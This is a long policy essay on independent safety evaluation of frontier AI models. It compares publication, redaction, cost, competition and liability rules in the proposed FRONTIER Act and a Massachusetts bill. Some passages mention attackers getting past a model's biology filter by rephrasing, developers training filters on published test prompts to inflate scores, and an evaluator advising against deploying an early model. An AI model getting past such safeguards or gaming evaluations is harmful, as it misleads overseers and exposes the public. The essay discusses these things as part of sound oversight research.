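Reputation works best when the people choosing the evaluator want accurate answers and can soon find out whether they got them. A bank lending to Larch might insist on an evaluator with a record of finding faults. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, and they think reputation matters more when there are few auditors. But they add that American experience suggests even a very concentrated market needs oversight. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation, and losing it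 destroyed the firm, but by then Enron's investors had already lost their money.

The FRONTIER Act shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm and sets no fine for an evaluator that knowingly misleads the government in a report, so it relies heavily on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary could make that threat credible by committing to repeat, say, one assessment in five without warning, using an evaluator that the developer did not choose. If the second evaluator always caught a lenient report and officials always acted on it, repeating one in five would make honesty more profitable for Birch with three clients, but still not with one.

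## What is published and who decides

If Birch tries only five rewordings of each dangerous request, a busy official may not notice, but a rival evaluator who reads the report probably would. Publication lets more people catch a lenient evaluation. How many more depends on who holds the full findings, who may release them and what they may remove first.

| | Optional testing | Licensed assessment under the FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation under the Massachusetts proposal |
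|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the full report? | The evaluator and the company | The evaluator, the company and federal officials | The evaluator and the company |
| Who publishes? | Whoever the contract allows | The company | The evaluator; the company must link to it |
| By when? | No fixed date | 30 days after the company receives it | 30 days after the company receives it |
| Who decides on cuts? | Usually the company, for its non-public information | The company, on grounds listed in the bill | Unclear, though the bill lists the grounds |
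| Who can challenge a cut? | Nobody with the power to reverse it | Federal officials and some state attorneys general | Nobody, under any special procedure |

### What contracts allow

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the cuts, which were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the public report. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

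That is probably true of the conclusions. But other researchers could have checked the evidence in the reasoning extracts, and the interim report would have helped show what OpenAI knew before the release.

Anthropic disclosed in its own system card that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell whether Apollo could have published that advice over Anthropic's objection, because the terms of contracts between developers and evaluators are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues write that readers of public documents often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

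The UK AI Security Institute has more standing than a contractor, but it too depends on companies for early access. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and would publish only selected results. That May it reported on five models without naming them. By 2026 it was naming models and describing their failures in detail. A government tester can therefore become more open without a law requiring it, though it could also become less open.

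An evaluator that wants complete freedom over what it publishes can work without the company's help, and so without needing its approval, as METR did with downloadable Chinese models. If the model is closed, an evaluator that refuses the company's contract can test only the public product.

Sometimes outside assessors mainly advise the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company spent several weeks showing assessors its test outputs and methods for the downloadable gpt-oss models and collecting their recommendations. METR published its own review in October 2025, about eleven weeks after the models were released. By then anyone could have downloaded them, and OpenAI could not have recalled them.

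Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1 and STREAM. AEF-1 is a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose about their own tests, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons. A shared standard helps because an evaluator that is the only one to insist on publishing may lose the work to one that doesn't, but it binds only those who adopt it.

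### Publication under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of its evaluator's report. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public version may also omit a confidential annex, but it must describe and justify anything left out.

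The term "risk-prevention mechanisms" could be read broadly. It could cover a finding that Larch's filter lets through 7% of dangerous requests, since that finding describes how the filter works. Larch could argue that publishing the number would help attackers. Officials could answer that withholding it is not "reasonably necessary", because attackers can find out for themselves that the filter sometimes fails.

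The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in can ask for a review if they think a cut is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and can read the full report in private. Suppose Larch publishes on 31 March and an attorney general objects on 30 April. The decision is due by 30 May, about three months after the evaluator delivered its report. The bill doesn't specify what happens next, but publishing a copy with excessive cuts would seem to breach the duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Customers, journalists and the evaluator can't demand a review, so excessive cuts could stand if no official asks for one.

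A journalist could not compel the government to release the missing passages either. The Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request a federal record, and an agency that withholds part of one must release whatever it can reasonably separate. The bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials entirely, including any harmless sentence that Larch had no good reason to remove. Officials might still choose to release something that isn't secret, but the bill doesn't require them to.

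**The bill gives the evaluator no right of its own to publish**, but doesn't forbid it to speak either. Larch may impose reasonable confidentiality requirements that are narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A contract that stopped an evaluator from repeating its one-sentence conclusion would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. But "confidential business information" is vague, and an evaluator that wanted to test its limits would have to challenge the client paying it.

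The evaluator can refer violations of the section to the federal attorney general and to those of states that have opted in. This may not help if Larch writes a flattering public summary, because the bill has no specific rule against a misleading summary of an assessment. It penalises misrepresentations in the company's filing to the Under Secretary and separately bans knowingly false statements in its release reports. Readers would have to compare the summary with whatever remained of the report.

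The duty to publish covers regular assessment reports but not the supplementary ones that evaluators send when something urgent changes. If Larch's evaluator reported on 17 May that a new phrasing defeats the filter, and its next regular report came on 1 September, the public might first read about the problem on 1 October. It would be sensible to withhold the phrasing in May, but harder to justify withholding the filter's failure from a hospital that relies on the model.

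Emergency orders have the same gap. The Secretary of Commerce must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with any necessary redactions, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order when the order takes effect. Congressional committees receive a copy within three days. Customers would notice if a popular model went offline, but might not notice an order restricting a model the company used only internally.

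Developers can redact the bill's compliance audit reports on similar grounds, but there is no procedure for challenging those redactions. The bill is also inconsistent about what the government sees. One clause gives officials access to the redacted audit report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress should resolve this inconsistency before passing the bill.

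### Publication in Massachusetts

Massachusetts would let the evaluator publish its report, and Amendment 471, in the Senate text, requires the company to post a conspicuous link to it. The evaluator could publish before the 30-day limit. Larch would lose the chance to frame the findings in its own summary, and readers could compare the evaluator's report with Larch's own risk report to see whether Larch had left out a finding.

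The underlying bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, permits redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The document must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

But the drafters wrote that clause for documents the company publishes, and it gives the power to redact to "the frontier developer". The amendment applies it to a report that someone else publishes. This could mean that the evaluator decides what to remove, using the company's list of grounds, or that Larch redacts the report and the evaluator publishes the rest. Larch could also impose reasonable confidentiality requirements before the work began, which would strengthen its position in a dispute. The negotiators could fix this with one sentence giving the evaluator the final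 decision, subject to a quick appeal to the attorney general.

An appeal would be useful because the amendment doesn't require the evaluator to send the full report to the state, so the attorney general would start with the same public version as everyone else. Under the federal bill, by contrast, officials see everything and the public sees what the company leaves in. Combining the two seems better than either alone, so that the evaluator publishes the report and an official holds the complete version and can check the cuts.

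In Massachusetts, the company itself publishes the annual compliance audit report, with a summary, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general.

The amendment also allows the attorney general to rate evaluators publicly. The criteria include the rigour of their published reasoning, their record of finding real problems, and feedback from developers and others. Such ratings would be nearly impossible if reports stayed private. Developers' opinions should probably count for little, since a developer might rate an evaluator highly for the wrong reasons.

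### What freedom to publish would achieve

In theory, companies might publish bad results even without a mandate. Suppose five companies hold reports scoring their safeguards at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If buyers know that every company has a report, they will assume that a silent company is about average, at 70. The companies with 90 and 80 publish to show that they are better. The average of the remaining three is 60, so the company with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 60. Only the company with 50 stays silent, and buyers can guess that its score is low.

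Buyers can press a company to publish an evaluation report only if they know the report exists. When even the existence of the test is confidential, buyers can't distinguish a company that is withholding results from one that nobody has tested, and the pressure disappears.

Antidepressant trials show how much the published record can differ from the full results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals later published. FDA reviewers had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and 3 were published as negative. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

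Journals may have rejected some of the negative papers, so companies may not be entirely to blame. Turner's comparison was possible only because a public agency held the complete set. Officials would hold a similar set under the FRONTIER Act, but because of the records exemption, researchers would need their cooperation to do a similar study.

Publication also changes how evaluators behave. Birch can tell Larch that Ash will read the report, so Birch can't leave out the weakness. Other researchers can see that Birch made five attempts where a hundred would have been realistic, and an insurer or a bank can ask Larch about it. Companies already publish summaries of their own assessments under California's SB 53, and an evaluator's report would add a judgement from outside the company.

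Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details should stay confidential and the rest takes expertise to interpret. They propose that auditors read the sensitive material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The freedom to publish those conclusions therefore matters more than full disclosure.

### Dangers of publication, and how to reduce them

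A report that explained exactly how to get past Larch's biology filter would help attackers. Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades by telling the maker first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. An AI evaluator could immediately publish the finding that about half of people who make ten attempts get past the filter, put the method in a confidential annex, and release a description of the method once Larch had repaired the filter. The delay needs an end date, or Larch could keep the method secret by never finishing the repair. Some details, such as a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus, should stay in the annex permanently.

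Trade secrets are harder to handle because they are sometimes the evidence itself. Anthropic's removal of most of METR's key evidence on research speed is the obvious example. A summary can help, for example by giving a range for a figure whose exact value a rival could use. The evaluator should also be free to state, in its own words, whether the cuts make the public version misleading. The FRONTIER Act requires a description of each cut but doesn't require the evaluator to vouch for the remaining text. Adding that requirement to the evaluator's signed certification would create almost no extra burden.

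Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator who will publish. An engineer who thinks the safety committee is a formality might say so informally to METR, but not to a state-mandated evaluator whose report will be public within a month. The evaluator can leave out names and quotations and keep interview notes in the annex, though in a team of four this may not hide who spoke. The objection applies mainly to publishing what individuals said. It is not a reason to withhold findings the evaluator can take from records, such as that the committee received its test results a day late.

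If Larch's 1,000 dangerous requests became public, developers could train filters to block them, and the test would no longer show whether the filters block other dangerous requests. An evaluator could publish 50 as examples and keep 950 private. If the filter later blocked 99% of the published requests but only 93% of the private ones, the gap would suggest that Larch had trained on the examples. A company that runs the model can record every request an evaluator sends, so the private set will still leak slowly and evaluators will need to keep writing new requests.

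Evaluators also make mistakes, and a widely reported false alarm can do damage that a correction won't undo. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without influence over the conclusions. To keep corrections separate from influence, the company could send them in writing and the evaluator could publish them with the report. Larch could point out that the evaluator tested last month's filter. If it also asked the evaluator to change "inadequate" to "could be strengthened", readers would see the request.

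### Restaurants, banks and hiring tools

For years, the most commonly cited evidence for compulsory disclosure came from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that scores had risen, diners had begun to take hygiene into account, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%.

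Daniel Ho and colleagues overturned the health result in 2019 using better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. Hospital admissions fell afterwards as the outbreak passed, including in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. In earlier work, Ho had found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grades.

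Scores can therefore rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient, and publication gives inspectors a reason to be lenient. Those inspectors were public employees. An evaluator that hopes to keep its client has more reason than they did to inflate a grade the client must publish. Diners also have a personal interest in avoiding food poisoning, while a company that buys Larch's model bears almost none of the risk of an epidemic. Larch's customers will therefore probably respond even less to a poor biology finding than diners do to a C grade.

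Bank stress tests show that publication can work when the examiners are credible. In spring 2009, American supervisors estimated that the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose about $600 billion in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but not by how much, and that share prices moved when the published shortfalls differed from what investors had expected. Confidence in the banks recovered, though other rescue measures were also under way.

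Europe published the results of its own bank stress tests in July 2010. Only seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by the end of November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The tests were lenient, and publishing the results had given people false reassurance.

The American tests had two advantages that an AI evaluation would lack. Supervisors could estimate losses from decades of data on loans, and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, so shortfalls were filled. A published finding that Larch's safeguards are inadequate would rest on much less certain numbers, and neither bill guarantees that the safeguards would be fixed. But detail is useful in both cases. Investors learned from the size of each bank's shortfall, and readers of an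 AI report would learn more from "half of attackers get through in ten tries" than from "adequate" or a grade.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a closer comparison for AI, and its results are discouraging. It requires employers that use certain tools to post a summary of a bias audit. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment can do more to protect AI companies than people, and letting companies decide privately whether a requirement applies to them is a good example of such a design.

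The FRONTIER Act is less exposed to this because its coverage depends on computing power, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would also publish a list of registered large developers. If the list showed which developers needed a licensed assessment and when each report was due, the public could at least tell when a report was missing.

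## Competition, cost and speed of release

Few developers would be registered, and some opponents of mandatory evaluation fear that it would keep the number small, leaving the largest developers with fewer competitors. An evaluation costs about the same for any developer, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A delayed release also does more harm to a start-up with one model to sell than to a company with twenty.

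Supporters, by contrast, argue that developers already cut testing short because a rival might release first, and that a rule binding all of them would let each test properly without falling behind. This claim and the opposing one could both be true, since a rule could reduce the pressure on five companies to release quickly and also keep a sixth from competing with them.

### A race between two companies

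Suppose Larch has one rival, Maple, and both are about to release similar models. Each can test thoroughly for $20 million or quickly for almost nothing. If they release at the same time, each earns $120 million. If only one tests quickly, it releases first and takes $50 million of the other's earnings. A quickly tested model is also more likely to cause an accident, and the scandal would hurt both companies, so each quick release costs each company an expected $30 million.

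The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars.

| | Maple tests thoroughly | Maple tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch tests thoroughly** | Larch 100, Maple 100 | Larch 20, Maple 140 |
| **Larch tests quickly** | Larch 140, Maple 20 | Larch 60, Maple 60 |

Larch earns $40 million more by testing quickly, whatever Maple does. Maple is in the same position, so both test quickly and earn $60 million each, though each would earn $100 million if both tested thoroughly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to the public.

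Whether companies race depends on how much being first is worth. In the example, a quick test saves Larch $20 million but adds $30 million in expected accident costs, so Larch would test thoroughly unless a head start were worth more than $10 million. The evidence from real companies is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies so that they need not always hold back while rivals go ahead, which suggests that they feel the pressure. But OpenAI also paused its most advanced training for eleven days in September, though no law required its rivals to pause.

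Larch and Maple could promise each other to test thoroughly, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law. A government can make thorough testing compulsory, or penalise a quick test by more than $40 million. The FRONTIER Act's fines of $1 million a day would pass $40 million in six weeks, but they are for shutting out an evaluator, not for testing quickly, so the bill would work mainly through publicity. Larch would do better to test thoroughly if a report that it had tested carelessly would cost it more than $40 million in lost customers.

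Publishing evaluation results could also make a race worse. In a 2013 model of competing AI teams, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. An evaluator's report that placed Larch just behind Maple might prompt Larch to hurry.

### Developers outside the rule

A common requirement helps only against rivals that have to obey it, which would include many foreign companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". But a foreign company that sells only at home could ignore all of these laws, and even if it sold in the United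 States, American officials would struggle to inspect its records or collect a fine.

The importance of this depends on how close the foreign company is. If it is six months behind, Larch can spend ten extra weeks on testing and still release first, but if it is only three weeks behind, that delay loses Larch its lead. The objection is therefore strongest against a law that holds back releases, and weaker against one that lets testing continue after a model goes on sale.

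Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with. An American company that publishes a model's weights would still have duties under the FRONTIER Act, which cites releasing weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment. But if an evaluator finds a serious fault a month after release, the company can't recall the copies, so the evaluation serves mostly as a warning. An emergency order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted together with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model.

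### Who is large enough

In a press release from Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says the act applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not to start-ups. This is true of the outside checks but not of the whole bill.

The compliance audit applies to frontier developers that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For the licensed assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion taken in and $10 billion spent. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the totals include affiliates' money and are recalculated on the first day of every month.

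There is no official list of which companies qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly exceed the higher limits. xAI probably does too, since its affiliates' revenue counts. Microsoft and Amazon are easily large enough, so their status depends on whether each has trained its own model above the computing threshold. The same is true of Alibaba in China, if the law applies to it. The lower tier may be nearly empty at first. Mistral, a French company, could plausibly belong to it if it has spent enough and trained a large enough model.

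Only developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test need an audit. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. With no revenue, a company like that could spend $20 billion without needing an audit.

Under the bill, any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its size, must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts computing used in both original training and later fine-tuning toward its threshold, so a start-up that adapts a very large downloadable model might be covered. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

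The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but can't lower them. When setting them, the Under Secretary must consider efficiency gains, which make dangerous models cheaper to train over time. If a company could build such a model for $300 million, only Congress could bring it under the audit rule.

### What an evaluation costs

Published estimates of audit costs are few and rough. When NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, collected comments on AI accountability, a unit of the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter called audit costs modest compared with development costs. Brundage and colleagues' estimates range from $300,000 for the most limited audit to several million dollars a year for the most thorough.

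The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that meeting the strictest requirements then under discussion in Europe, which covered more than audits, would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, though it says its assumptions were very conservative. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an official estimate that California's rules on risk assessments would cost businesses $89 million to $354 million in the first year. This broader figure is less useful because it covers many ordinary companies and assumes an average wage of $56.40 an hour, far below what frontier AI specialists earn.

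METR's study of Anthropic is a better starting point for estimating cost. It took about 27.5 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours, which would cost $330,000 if a specialist firm charged $300 an hour. Twelve such studies a year, examining four dangers three times each, would cost about $4 million. With an allowance for computing and security, $5 million a year is a reasonable guess for a licensed assessment. A compliance audit might cost $1 million a year.

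| | Just over the lower limits | Just over the higher limits | Ten times the higher limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue over 36 months | $50 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Outside checks | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and licensed assessment | Compliance audit and licensed assessment |
| Cost over 36 months | $3 million | $18 million | $18 million |
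| Share of AI spending | 0.3% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Share of revenue | 6% | 0.36% | 0.036% |

Costs fall more heavily on smaller developers, as opponents expect, but they are too small to decide who can compete. A company that spends $1 billion on AI development can probably afford another $3 million. Even if its own staff and lawyers cost three times as much as the auditor, the total would be 1.2% of its AI spending. The objection would be much stronger without size limits, because a company spending $50 million on AI over three years would pay 36% of that for the same two checks.

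*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks and damage to a company's reputation, as well as added expense, as drawbacks of third-party review, and suggests that practices from other industries could partly reduce all three. A small developer with one product would probably find a critical report harder to survive than Google would.

### Smaller companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

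Early estimates of audit costs can be much too low. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made public companies assess their controls over financial reporting and hire an auditor to check the assessment. In 2003 the SEC expected a company's own share of this work to cost about $91,000 a year on average. In 2005, 217 companies told Financial Executives International, a professional association, that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, because these companies were unusually large and their figure included auditors' fees, but the SEC had plainly expected a lighter burden. Costs fell after regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the riskiest controls.

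Small companies bore a heavier burden for their size. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the typical company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the typical company worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. The act does not explain the whole difference, because small companies had paid proportionally more before it too. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted most companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares from the auditor's check.

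Exemptions can lead companies to change their behavior to stay exempt. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies with a reason to stay under the $75 million limit invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. An AI developer would gain little by keeping its spending below $10 billion to save $15 million on assessments, though it might do so to avoid the scrutiny.

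The AI bills have included size limits from the start, the main precaution that Congress took late with Sarbanes-Oxley. The $1 million and $5 million estimates could still be as far below the real cost as the SEC's $91,000 estimate was. If both were ten times too low, a developer just over the lower limits would spend 3% of its AI budget on the audit, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't drive it out of the market.

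### Does release have to wait?

Delay can be dangerous, as OpenAI argues in the warning Ryan reported about cybersecurity models. Suppose Larch's new model can find and repair flaws in hospital software. If a review delays its release by four weeks, criminals have four more weeks to exploit those flaws.

But a model that finds flaws for hospitals can also find them for criminals, so releasing it to everyone at once is also risky. Larch could give it to hospitals and software makers first and open it to the public after more testing. The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for this. If a developer supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it can send its release report to the Under Secretary and postpone publishing the report until a wider release.

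The European Code of Practice is the rule most likely to cause delay, because it normally requires outside testing before release. The FRONTIER Act, the Massachusetts Senate text and the Illinois law don't require developers to wait for an evaluator or auditor before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must have a current registration and publish a report by the day of release, but it prepares both documents itself.

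Evaluations might still slow releases indirectly. Larch may prefer to wait for a good report before launching a model, or a bank may refuse to buy the model without one. Strict rules on mandatory repairs under the FRONTIER Act could also keep a model off the market until its developer had fixed it. OpenAI's warning is reasonable as a description of these indirect pressures.

The evaluation cycles may be too slow for the pace of releases. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and by early December outside testers were reporting on two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If an evaluator had finished its work on 22 September, its next evaluation would have been due by 20 January in Massachusetts, and its next report by 22 March under the FRONTIER Act. Customers could have been using both newer models for weeks before an evaluator had to examine either.

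Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products. They want companies to tell auditors about important changes in advance, but admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new evaluation. The FRONTIER Act leaves part of that question to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to define a "substantial modification" and could order an extra assessment after such a change.

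An evaluator could also begin before release, because the bill's assessments cover models that a company uses internally. Larch's evaluator could start on a new model while Larch's staff were still testing it. This would add little delay and give Larch a chance to fix faults before customers found them. The evaluator would need enough spare staff to follow a release schedule that Larch could change at any time.

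### One federal rule or many state rules

Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The fixed-cost argument supports this position. If ten states each required their own $1 million audit every year, a developer would pay $30 million over three years. That is 3% of AI spending for a company just over the FRONTIER Act's lower limit and 0.03% for one that spends $100 billion. Differing state rules would therefore do more to entrench the largest developers than a single federal rule would.

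The bill solves this by pre-emption, meaning federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. States could not adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

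The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the bill developed, would have displaced state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption has no end date, though it covers fewer subjects. Even the three-year version met strong resistance. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft.

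Carson's objection is strong because the federal audit applies only to developers above the size limits, while the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. A company that had spent $20 billion and earned nothing would need no federal audit, and no state could require one. Congress could fix this by letting states regulate developers that the federal audit rule doesn't cover.

Timing is a second problem. If Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would probably never begin, but the federal compliance audits would start by 1 March 2028, so the public would lose only two months of auditing. Massachusetts would lose more if its proposal had become law. Evaluations there would have become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and pre-emption could end them before the first was finished. If the first federal licence were granted on 1 January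 2028, the federal duty to hire an evaluator would begin 22 months after the state duty ended.

States are also useful for testing rules when nobody knows which will work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose what they do, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. The same caution applies to Congress, because a permanent national rule would end the state experiments before they produced much evidence. States could reduce duplication without federal pre-emption by accepting each other's audits, much as Illinois already accepts a designated federal law with equivalent or stricter audits. Mutual acceptance would work less well for assessments of whether safeguards are adequate, because one state might accept a safeguard that another would reject.

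### Too few evaluators

A national mandate could also concentrate power in a few evaluators. If two firms assessed every large developer, a fault in their shared methods would go unnoticed across the industry, and both could charge high fees. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors partly to avoid a single point of failure. They advise governments to monitor capacity and, if a few firms dominate, to train more auditors or encourage new firms.

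Financial auditing shows how hard it is to discipline a firm that clients can't replace. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large firms, which still audit nearly all of the biggest American companies. In 2005 federal prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but they accepted a settlement of $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors settled partly because they feared reducing four firms to three. If there were only two AI evaluators, an official would find it even harder to revoke the licence of one of them.

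A shortage of evaluators could also entrench large developers more than audit fees would. Once the licensing system is running, a company that crosses the FRONTIER Act's higher limits has 90 days to hire a licensed evaluator, but established developers may already have booked all the qualified firms. Unlike the European Code, the bill makes no exception for a company that searches and can't find an evaluator, so a newcomer could owe up to $1 million a day for a shortage it didn't cause. At that rate, 90 days of fines would far exceed the price of the assessment. The Under Secretary should be able to extend the deadline for a company that can prove it has tried to hire an evaluator.

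The Massachusetts bill addresses the shortage of evaluators more directly. It would require the state's attorney general to fund new organisations that want to become evaluators, and the attorney general could also arrange pooled funding if the legislature appropriated money for it. The FRONTIER Act provides no money for new evaluators, though the yearly report to Congress would identify what was keeping them out. Both bills let small specialists do part of an evaluation, so a biology laboratory could take part without being able to test for hacking.

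## Liability and insurance

A biology laboratory that earns $200,000 for testing one part of a model could face a claim for billions if the model later helps cause a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all such claims but leave developers exposed to them. Other laws and proposals instead help a developer in court if it has passed an outside check.

### One cyberattack

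Suppose Larch sells a model that is good at finding software flaws. In March, Birch assesses Larch's safeguards and concludes that they are adequate. Birch also notes in its report that a customer Larch has blocked can open another account, and suggests checking the identity of new customers. Larch puts this off because the checks would cost $3 million a year.

In August, criminals open 60 accounts and use the model to build a program that wipes computers at 300 freight companies, none of them Larch customers. Nobody is hurt, but the companies lose $1.2 billion in data and equipment, and another $800 million in business while their lorries stand idle.

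### How a developer can be liable today

The freight companies would probably sue Larch for negligence. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The companies would have to prove that Larch owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused losses the law compensates.

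To show that Larch fell short, they would point to a precaution it left out. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose identity checks costing $3 million would have cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss of data and equipment would have fallen by $4.8 million a year, from $6 million to $1.2 million. That is more than the checks would have cost, so a careful company would have made them. In a real case, the two sides' experts would disagree about both probabilities.

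Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that current law is too easy on developers because it holds them liable only if they fail to adopt well-established precautions that victims can prove would have worked. Few precautions in AI are well established. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It points out that American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not just what is common, so voluntary guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework can already carry legal weight. In a 1932 case that supports this, the court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs had none.

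Larch's own framework could help either side in a lawsuit. If the framework lists cyberattacks by criminals as a danger, Larch can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen one. If Larch broke a promise in the framework, a court would usually let the jury hear about it, though a company's own rule doesn't automatically become the legal standard. If Larch kept every promise, its lawyers would present that as evidence of care.

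Birch's suggestion is more damaging because it shows that Larch knew about the weakness five months before the attack. In many states, a jury that finds conscious disregard of a known danger can award punitive damages on top of compensation. Federal rules of evidence generally stop victims from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so Larch could introduce identity checks in September without giving the companies evidence against it. That rule does not cover Birch's March warning, which came before the attack.

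When outside testing is optional, a company that commissions it can face greater liability than a rival that doesn't. A developer may therefore avoid testing that could reveal risks, an option that mandatory evaluation removes.

Much of this is untested. Larch would argue that the criminals caused the loss. Courts sometimes hold a business responsible for crimes it should have foreseen, such as an assault in a hotel with broken locks, but they have little experience of applying this principle to a general-purpose tool with millions of honest users. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as a response to concerns that existing law might struggle with AI.

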